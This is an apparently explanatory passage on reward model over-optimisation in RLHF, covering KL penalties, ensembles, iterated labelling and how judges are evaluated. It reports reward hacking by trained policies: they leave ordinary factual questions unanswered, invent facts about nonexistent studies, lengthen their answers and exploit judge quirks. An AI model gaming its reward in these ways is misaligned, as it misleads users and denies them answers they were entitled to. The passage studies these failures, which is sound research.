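Gao and colleagues mostly trained without a KL penalty, whereas developers usually include one. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used a penalty of 0.005. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters, built on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, against proxies built on the same two models. For the gold score, they averaged the scores of two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 models.

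The gold score levelled off, dropping by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak in any of the four combinations of policy and proxy. But the proxy score kept rising, and by the end between 41% and 66% of its gain had no matching gain in gold score. In one run this share rose from 7% after 50 updates to 39% after 600, so the later updates mostly raised the proxy score without improving the gold score.

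The researchers credit the KL penalty with preventing a larger fall in the gold score, but the evidence is thin. The score fell by 0.067 standard deviations with a penalty of 0.001, and by at most 0.007 with the stronger penalties of 0.01 and 0.05. Each figure comes from a single run, and the main experiments varied by more than the difference between these results.

Both proxies ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly, but they had different weaknesses. The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident detail, and policies trained against it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before reinforcement learning. The Llama proxy gave higher scores to answers that appeared diligent. Policies trained against it left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead.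 For one of these policies, the average answer grew from 218 to 847 tokens.

Neither proxy penalised or strongly rewarded agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, and the policies' tendency to agree hardly changed during training. The policies learned the errors that raised their scores. A test of static accuracy would not have revealed either weakness, because both proxies scored the same.

### How many comparisons support a KL budget

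Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data on over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simplified model. They imagine a large set of possible answers whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. A dataset contains labels for $M$ pairs of answers, picked without any knowledge of the rewards. A policy then chooses an answer, with a KL budget of $K$, the furthest it may move from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Its average gain $\Delta$ over that reference policy satisfies

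$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Leaving out constants, the gain grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$. Either the data or the KL budget sets the limit, and increasing the other doesn't help.

The proof deals with the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it starts with the reference policy, whose choice has nothing to do with the rewards. The reward $R$ of its answer is therefore an ordinary draw from the normal distribution with mean $\mu$, and for any positive $t$ the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. A standard inequality then limits how far an average can move when a distribution changes by $K$ nats: the new average of any quantity $f$ is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the old average of $e^f$. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives

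$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every positive $t$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Since $\sqrt{K}$ is the distance $d$, this minimum is proportional to $d$, which agrees with the nearly straight early part of the best-of-N curve.

The data limit the gain because $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers. The labels give no information about any other answer, so choosing an unlabelled one brings no gain on average. About $2pM$ of the labelled answers are relevant to the prompt, and the policy can't do better than pick the best of them. Let $Z$ be how far that answer is above the mean, or zero if it is below the mean. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ over the relevant labelled answers, and its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Taking the logarithm,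 dividing by $t$ and again choosing the best $t$ gives the bound $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The growth is slow because draws far above the mean of a normal distribution are very rare. The best of 100 draws is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only 3.9.

Aouad and colleagues also proved that a policy can get close to this limit if the dataset is designed well. With 300,000 comparisons, a team could compare every pair among 774 answers once. This would rank all the answers, and the policy could pick the best relevant one. For large datasets and budgets, the gain is within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit. Noisy labels don't change the form of the result, but they increase the data needed before it applies.

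The theory suggests setting the KL budget near $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget leaves possible gains unused, and a larger one gives the policy room to exploit errors. This is hard to apply because nobody knows $p$, the degree to which comparisons about one prompt carry over to another. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget would be about 6.4 nats if one answer in a thousand is relevant and 11 nats if one in ten is. For best-of-N, these budgets correspond to about 1,600 samples and more than 160,000.

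### Testing the square-root law

To test the formula, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 pairs of answers per prompt. For each proxy they then recorded the highest gold gain that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers each. They fitted four curves with two free constants apiece, of the form $a + b\,f(M)$. The table shows the share of the variation ($R^2$) that each curve explains:

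| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, clean labels | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy labels | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy labels | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They hardly separate $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, and $\log M$ fits slightly better in the second row. The two curves have almost the same shape over this range: when drawn through the same endpoints, they differ at the midpoint by only about 4% of the total rise. Statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The experiment therefore strongly supports slow, roughly logarithmic growth, but only weakly supports $\sqrt{\log M}$ in particular.

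If the square root is right, extra comparisons help little. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6 and its square root by about 40%. Raising the square root by another 40% would take roughly 60 billion comparisons. Going from 300,000 to the 15 million used for WorldPM would raise it by about 14%. The measured gain can grow by a different proportion than the square root, because the fitted curves also include the constant $a$.

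Several of the theory's assumptions are doubtful. Gold scores for the four prompts the researchers examined were skewed rather than normally distributed, with a longer tail of bad answers than of good ones. The theory also treats every answer's reward as independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about any others. Real reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers. Every answer in the test was new to the proxies, so the theorem, read literally, would predict no gain. The close fit is evidence that the formula describes real reward models, but the proof doesn't explain why it does.

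The test also used no human labels and trained no policies. It used best-of-N and a reweighting of fixed samples that imitates ideal reinforcement learning. The researchers used the gold score to find the best $N$ for each proxy, but a team in practice doesn't have that score. The theory also assumes that the comparison pairs are fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover a team that collects new comparisons as the policy changes.

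### Limiting the KL divergence

The most common safeguard is the KL penalty. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold score at a given divergence, but those with it stopped diverging sooner. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, a penalty can stop a policy before its gold score starts to fall, but it can't raise the highest gold score the policy can reach.

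*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time raises its average score by 10 points, while its KL divergence from the starting policy grows by less than 0.1 nats. With a penalty coefficient $\beta$ of 0.05, the penalty is less than 0.005 points. When errors have heavy tails, the average score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and the policy gets no better.

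If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the researchers proved that the best policy's true quality instead keeps growing as the penalty is relaxed. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters and mostly found light ones. They also searched for text that the larger model would overrate, but found nothing worth exploiting. Producing the best result 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats and raised the average score by about 0.02 points.

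That is reassuring about enormous errors, but the independence assumption probably fails, because errors often correlate with features such as length. Limiting the range of scores also removes the problem of heavy tails. A generative judge that rates helpfulness from 1 to 5 has a limited range, but it can still overrate many answers by a point or two.

### Ensembles

Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer less when their scores for it differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried combining the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If the five models score an answer 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 and 0.3, the average is 1.62, the lowest score is 0.3, and the average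 minus half the variance is 1.40.

With best-of-N up to 12,500 samples, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but plain averaging did when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three methods raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with the noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious methods needed a KL penalty of only 0.01 to prevent over-optimisation. A single proxy needed 0.2, which noticeably reduced the final gold score. Four or five proxies gave most of the benefit. The largest proxy had only 1.3 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the labels.

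Results with human labels were less encouraging. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models from scratch with different seeds and made five reward models from each. They used these reward models for best-of-N selection of summaries, and a larger reward model judged the win rate against the starting policy. A single reward model with 3 billion parameters reached 85.3% on average. An ensemble of five that shared a pretrained model reached 87.3%, and an ensemble of five with different pretrained models reached 90%. Reward models built on the same pretrained network tend to make the same mistakes, so combining them corrects fewer errors.

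Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members were wrong in the same way. Far from the training data, the reward models can all extrapolate the same wrong rule, and their agreement then makes a bad answer look reliable. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led the policy to leave out numbers, which avoided the risk of getting them wrong.

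Scores from different models in an ensemble are not directly comparable, because each model adds a different arbitrary constant to its scores for a prompt. The lowest of five scores may therefore come from the model with the lowest constant, not the one that scores the answer worst relative to other answers. To reduce this problem, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

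An ensemble needs more memory and computation with each reward model added. Five scalar models of 72 billion parameters would need 720 GB for their weights and five times the scoring computation of one. An ensemble built from different pretrained models would also need five pretraining runs at that size. Ensembles of small reward models need little memory or computation and are clearly worthwhile, but for very large ones, nobody has published a test of whether five models are better than one that uses the same total computation.

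### Refreshing the comparisons

Because comparisons go out of date as the policy changes, a third approach is to collect new ones of its latest answers, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with the same coefficients each time, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d) + \beta d \log k.$$

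Refreshing therefore adds $\beta d \log k$. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The formula can't hold for very many rounds, because the curve is inaccurate at short distances.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

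Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round it had four times as much data, so part of the improvement came from quantity. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 prompts also did much better than those from the first round, which shows that fresh comparisons help even with the same amount of data. At the smaller size, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, but at the larger size it came close to training on all the comparisons.

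The starting point for each round also mattered. Returning to the original policy every time and training it against the new reward model was the most reliable method. Policies that continued from the previous round did worst. They over-optimised in the second round and didn't recover, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. Mixing the weights of the old and new policies helped on average but didn't fix the worst runs. The formula from Gao and colleagues assumes that each round continues from the last, so it describes the method that worked worst here.

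The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 would have labelled new comparisons for 1,000 prompts in about half a week, so the labelling is not a large expense. Restarting is more expensive because the team repeats all of reinforcement learning in every round. To avoid restarting, the team has to stop each round before the policy over-optimises, but the reward model's own score does not show when that happens.

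## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse policy

Teams usually choose a reward model by its static accuracy, the share of test pairs it ranks correctly, and assume that a more accurate model will train a better policy. To check this, they would have to train a policy against every candidate and have people judge the results, which *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes as expensive and noisy. The outcome also depends on the learning algorithm, the policy and the amount of training. Running a benchmark is far quicker. Malik and colleagues need about eight minutes to run RewardBench 2 on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model.

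A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy for three reasons. The accuracy test may use answers unlike those the policy writes during training. Two reward models can make the same number of mistakes, but one model's mistakes may be much easier for a policy to exploit. And a reward model can rank answers correctly but give them nearly the same score, which leaves the policy little to learn from.

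### Tests on other models' answers

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models and varied the source of the answers in the training pairs. Some answers came from the policy they were about to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and the rest were other models' answers from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model labelled all the pairs and served as the gold model.

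| Training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% |

On a test built from UltraFeedback, the last model would score 13 points higher than the first, although the last model is the worst of the five at ranking the policy's responses. In these experiments, reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback but poor at ranking the policy's responses trained poor policies and tended to cause over-optimisation.

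Testing a reward model on the policy's own answers helps less than one might expect. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine. Accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted the results of PPO slightly better than accuracy on RewardBench's original answers did, with rank correlations of 0.65 and 0.61 respectively. For best-of-N, accuracy on the policy's own answers was the worse predictor, with a correlation of 0.64 compared with 0.75 for the original answers.

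The quality of the test answers mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs for PPO compared a top-ranked answer with a middling one, while those for best-of-N compared a middling answer with a poor one. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further from its starting point, so by the end of training the reward model mostly has to distinguish between answers that the starting policy would rarely have given.

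### Mistakes a policy can exploit

Two equally accurate reward models can do very different amounts of harm, depending on whether their mistakes are random or systematic. Random mistakes push the policy in different directions and largely cancel out over many updates, while systematic mistakes, such as overrating confident detail, push it the same way every time.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, write this out for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let $\Delta$ measure how much more strongly the policy favours the better answer in a pair than its frozen reference copy does. If the reward model labels the pair wrongly, the gradient of the loss changes by

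$$\nabla \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \nabla \ell_{\text{right}} = \beta\,\nabla \Delta,$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's counterpart of the KL coefficient. The total effect of the mistakes is the sum of these terms over all the mislabelled pairs. Accuracy counts how many terms there are, but not how large they are or whether they point the same way.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, give a striking example. They compared two generative judges: Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and RRM-32B, a specialised reward model more than twice its size. The two had nearly the same accuracy on three benchmarks, but RRM-32B more often reached the right verdict for a wrong reason:

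| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE's human votes | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with a wrong reason, PPE | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against each judge. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained against RRM-32B collapsed.

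If a reward model scores the right answer higher because of its bullet points, it will also score a bad answer higher for having them, and the policy can easily add bullet points. This may have happened with RRM-32B, though one pair of runs isn't enough to prove it.

In the same experiments, training an 8-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7% to 89.2%. But the policy trained against it averaged 57.6 on eight tests, slightly below the 58.1 for a policy trained against the judge before this training. When Lai and colleagues instead rewarded the judge only if both its verdict and its reason were right, its accuracy was similar, at 89.8%, but the policy averaged 59.7.

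Across all the judges studied, accuracy correlated only weakly with the policy's results, at 0.22 to 0.38 depending on the benchmark. The share of judgements with both the right verdict and the right reason correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the study covered only a handful of judges, all with an accuracy between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3. Such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation, since noise accounts for more of the differences. The researchers also trained some of the judges to do well on the second measure. Still, checking the reasons clearly revealed a difference between the judges that accuracy did not show.

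*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pair among OpenAI's models. o3 and o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini gave the human experts' reasons only about half as often as o3 did. In one example, people rejected an advertisement because it exceeded a limit of 100 characters and left out the product's name. o3 noticed both faults. o3-mini also preferred the other advertisement, but for its emoji and its heading, which stated that the text was under 100 characters.

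### Correct rankings with a weak signal

Static accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which determine how strongly each update changes the policy. Razin and colleagues measure these gaps by the reward variance, the variance of the scores over the answers the policy is likely to give to a prompt.

Suppose a policy gives four answers to a prompt with equal probability, and two reward models score them as follows:

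| Answer | True quality | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| B | 3 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| C | 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| D | 1 | 0.00 | 0.2 |

Model P ranks all six pairs correctly. Model Q puts B last, so it gets two of the six wrong. But Q's scores have a variance of 0.097, compared with 0.000125 for P's.

In the simplest kind of policy, each answer has its own adjustable weight. An update changes that weight in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its score and the average. For answer A, this product is about 0.004 with model P (0.25 × 0.015) and about 0.13 with model Q (0.25 × 0.525). The combined changes to all four answers make the policy's true quality rise 19 times as fast at first with Q, the less accurate model, as with P.

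Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}.$$

The proof starts from the known result that the gradient shrinks with the reward variance. A small gradient could still grow quickly once training began, but the researchers rule this out by showing that the higher derivatives also shrink. In the example, P's variance is 775 times smaller than Q's, so P's minimum time is about nine times as long. The actual slowdown can be greater, and in this example it is.

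They also prove that for any simple policy of this kind, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly. Another model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can train the same policy quickly by scoring one good answer far above all the rest. These are constructed extremes, and the theorem doesn't establish how often real reward models come close to them.

To test the idea, the researchers squeezed the gold model's scores together without changing any ranking. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that differences in units would not affect the results. The squeezed model had perfect accuracy and a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the five trained models. It improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first passes over the prompts, one trained model improved the policy more than the original gold scores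 did, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the advantage of the less accurate models faded, and the gold scores of policies trained with them levelled off earlier or fell.

After one pass, the rise in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. The comparison includes the squeezed model, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. The effects of variance and accuracy can't be separated using the five trained models either, because those with the highest variance were also the most accurate on the policy's own answers. Variance and accuracy together predicted the rise best, with a correlation of 0.94.

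The size of the problem depends on the algorithm. The main experiments used RLOO, which subtracts the average score of the other answers to the prompt but doesn't rescale the result. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, which would undo the squeezing. Under GRPO, true quality in the example would at first rise about one and a half times as fast with the accurate model P. But dividing by a tiny standard deviation also magnifies rounding errors and other noise in the scores. For best-of-N, the size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

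### Reasoning judges and answer-only judges

In October 2026, Raychev and colleagues published a test of the assumption for generative judges in creative writing, where no program can check the answers. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

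The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 pairs of stories for training smaller judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each size came in two versions. The answer-only judge learned to imitate the gold judge's verdicts and wrote nothing else. The reasoning judge, trained with GRPO, wrote out its thoughts before the verdict.

The policies had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and trained with online DPO. In each update, the policy wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts, the judge picked the better story in each pair, and the policy learned from the judge's choices. Every ten updates, the gold judge compared stories from the different policies, and its verdicts determined the policies' Elo ratings. A 100-point lead predicts a win rate of 64%.

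At every size, the reasoning judge matched the gold labels on held-out stories more often than the answer-only judge. But the answer-only judge trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of the eight settings:

| Policy | Judge | Answer-only lead at peak (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
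| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead was 126 points, or a predicted win rate of 67%. The intervals include only the uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons. Each result comes from a single training run, so a second run could differ by more than the intervals indicate.

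The policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, ending training an average of 130 points below their peak, compared with 60 for the others. In one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between updates 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

Training the judge for longer could also make it worse at training a policy. The researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points during its training and trained a policy with each version. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. This is a single comparison with no published margin, so it is a reason to try earlier checkpoints but doesn't establish a rule for when to stop training.

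Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, peak ratings for answer-only judges were 1,488 at 4 billion parameters, 1,549 at 8 billion and 1,719 at 14 billion. The trend was less regular for reasoning judges, whose ratings fell from 1,507 at 8 billion parameters to 1,451 at 14 billion. A formula fitted to the average of each run's five best ratings gives these gains in Elo:

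| | Doubling the policy | Doubling the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-only judges | 176 | 136 |
| Reasoning judges | 119 | 116 |

The formula explains 95% of the variation, but its six coefficients were fitted to only 16 results. It summarises these runs but gives little basis for predicting what a 72-billion-parameter judge would do.

Among policies trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the largest declined earliest. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about update 130, the 4-billion-parameter one at about update 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. Gao and colleagues found no such effect with their two policy sizes, so it may depend on the judge or the algorithm.

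### How far the creative-writing result goes

The experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the gap, because the answer-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning. The gold judge was also an answer-only Qwen3 model, so the smaller answer-only judges may have shared its preferences in ways that the test on human-written stories did not measure.

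The winning stories may not have been as much better as the gold ratings implied. Raychev and colleagues had a second judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, compare stories from the best policies in two settings, both with a 4-billion-parameter policy. It chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons. In the setting with 4-billion-parameter judges, it chose that side in 17 of 40, although the gold ratings implied a win rate of 69%. In the setting with 14-billion-parameter judges, it did so in 25 of 40, against an implied 82%. Both counts are too low to be explained by chance if the gold ratings were right, so much of the lead seems to be specific to the gold judge.

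The winning policies had also become repetitive. When the policy and judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

These weaknesses affect the claim that answer-only judges train policies that write better. They matter much less for the claim that accuracy is a poor guide to how good a policy the judge will train, because the same gold judge supplied both the test labels and the final ratings. The judges that agreed with it more often usually trained policies that it rated lower.

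### Matching the reward model to the policy

A reward model can also train one policy well and another poorly. Razin and colleagues trained several policies against four public reward models, and the reward model that produced the highest gold score differed between policies. The same reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models on one policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 family. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table shows some of the results:

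| Reward model's starting network | Training data | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Tulu and Skywork | 68.7 | 59.8 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 55.6 | 60.7 |
| Tulu | Tulu | 49.8 | 60.2 |
| Tulu | Skywork | 66.7 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 54.5 |
| Tulu | Tulu, reversed labels | 6.1 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based model had the highest benchmark score of the 17 but hardly improved the policy. A Tulu-based model that scored 23 points lower raised the policy's average by six points. The two starting networks come from the same Llama base model and differ only in later training. Reward models trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run also did worse.

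The researchers therefore advise teams to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of downloading the model itself. Each team would train its own reward model on the same data, starting from a network closely related to its policy. A close relationship isn't strictly necessary, because NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano against a much larger reasoning judge built on Qwen. The advice may apply mainly to small scalar reward models.

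### When accuracy did predict the result

Accuracy is still useful for telling bad reward models from adequate ones. In the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues, matched reward models that scored below about 45 on RewardBench 2 trained clearly worse policies. Among those that scored between 50 and 69, the score made almost no difference to the policy.

Another is best-of-N, where the policy stays fixed and can't adapt to the reward model's errors. Across 113 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers the models picked from 16 candidates. The Llama-based model that did badly with PPO was the best of the 17 at best-of-N.

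Wen and colleagues describe the link between reward model accuracy and policy performance as weak, although their rank correlations of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO are moderate to strong. Their reward models differed only in how many labels the researchers reversed at random. Real reward models also differ in their systematic errors, so accuracy probably predicts policy performance less well in practice.

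The best evidence with human judges comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024), which used nine reward models to train copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The trained models were then put on Chatbot Arena, where people cast 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes predicted the final ratings better than any other measure tested, with a correlation of 0.77. Its score in its weakest categories predicted them slightly better than its average score did. A policy may need only one weakness to exploit, and *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) likewise suggests that leaderboards look for shortcomings instead of averaging scores.

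For the same nine models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model produced the lowest-rated policy of the nine, at 1,172, slightly below the Llama model without this training, at 1,178. A 70-billion-parameter reward model produced the highest-rated policy, at 1,216, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family produced one rated 1,209.

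Two features of the experiment made accuracy more likely to predict policy quality. Arena voters supplied both the test pairs and the final ratings. The policies also learned from a fixed set of answers that the reward models had scored once, so they could not find new answers that the reward models overrated. Accuracy seems to predict policy quality well when the test resembles the final use and the policy doesn't move far from its starting point, but poorly when the policy keeps training against the same reward model.

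### Choosing a reward model

A benchmark is useful for ruling out weak reward models, but small differences between the top scores are not a good reason to choose one model over another. The next step is to test the remaining models on new answers from the policy to the prompts planned for training. Several answers per prompt are better than two. When Wen and colleagues used five, accuracy predicted the results of PPO slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.64.

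The team can use the same answers to check whether a reward model scores them far enough apart to give a useful signal. For a generative judge, the team should also read a sample of correct verdicts and check the reasons given for them. The team should look at the weakest category as well as the average.

Then the team can run short trials with two or three candidate reward models, including earlier checkpoints of the same model. People, or at least a judge from a different model family, should compare the resulting policies' answers. But *Open Problems* notes that people who approve of wrong answers when labelling the training data may do so again when evaluating the policy.

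If the true win rate is 60%, it typically takes about 100 comparisons for the 95% interval to exclude an even split. If it is 55%, it takes about 400. At 10 to 70 cents per label, 400 comparisons cost 40 to 280 dollars, which is little next to the cost of a full training run.

A trial that is too short favours reward models that raise quality quickly and does not reveal which ones later make the policy worse. In the creative-writing experiment, a trial of 100 updates would have missed every peak described above. It therefore helps to save the policy at regular intervals, compare the late versions with the earlier ones, and repeat the accuracy test on the late versions' answers.

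Comparing judges on a much smaller policy to save money is risky. In that experiment, a trial with the 0.6-billion-parameter policy would have slightly favoured the reasoning judge. But when the 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with the reasoning judge, its peak rating was 302 points lower than with the answer-only judge.

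## What large reward models are needed for

A large reward model takes up GPUs and slows down every policy update, and higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better policy. It is still worth building mainly when the policy has become too capable for smaller reward models to judge reliably, the tasks have no automatic check, other models need labels to learn from, or the standard for a good answer keeps changing.

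### Keeping up with a stronger policy

NVIDIA built its 550-billion-parameter judge because its larger policies exploited weaknesses in the reward model more, particularly when the reward model was smaller or less capable. Judges that reason in writing helped, but substantial failures remained. It is plausible that stronger policies exploit weak judges more, because a judge that can't follow a proof scores a convincing wrong one as highly as a correct one, and a stronger policy can write more convincing proofs.

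NVIDIA's explanation doesn't compare policies trained against the large judge with policies trained against a smaller one. NVIDIA increased the judge's training data along with its size, so comparing the old and new judges wouldn't isolate the effect of size.

Three other groups varied the judge's size and kept the rest of the setup the same. In *Are Tools Always Beneficial?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to answer questions about images. A program first compared each answer with a reference answer. If the wording differed, an ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model checked whether the meaning was the same. This task is simpler than predicting preferences, as a reward model does.

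In *CODESCALER*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained scalar reward models for code. They took their labels from unit tests, counting a solution that passed every test as better than one that failed any. They then used each reward model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy.

*RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trains image generators with judges that compare a new image with a reference image. The reward is the probability the judge gives to "yes" when asked whether the new image is better. People then checked whether the trained generators' images matched their prompts.

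| Task | Before training | Smallest judge | Largest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about small details in images | 69.1 | 80.1 (7 billion) | 90.1 (72 billion) |
| Coding, average of four tests | 25.0 | 35.4 (1.7 billion) | 38.6 (8 billion) |
| Images from Seedream 3.0 | 74.1 | 74.9 (1 billion) | 84.8 (26 billion) |
| Images from FLUX.1 | 67.0 | 70.7 (1 billion) | 73.6 (26 billion) |

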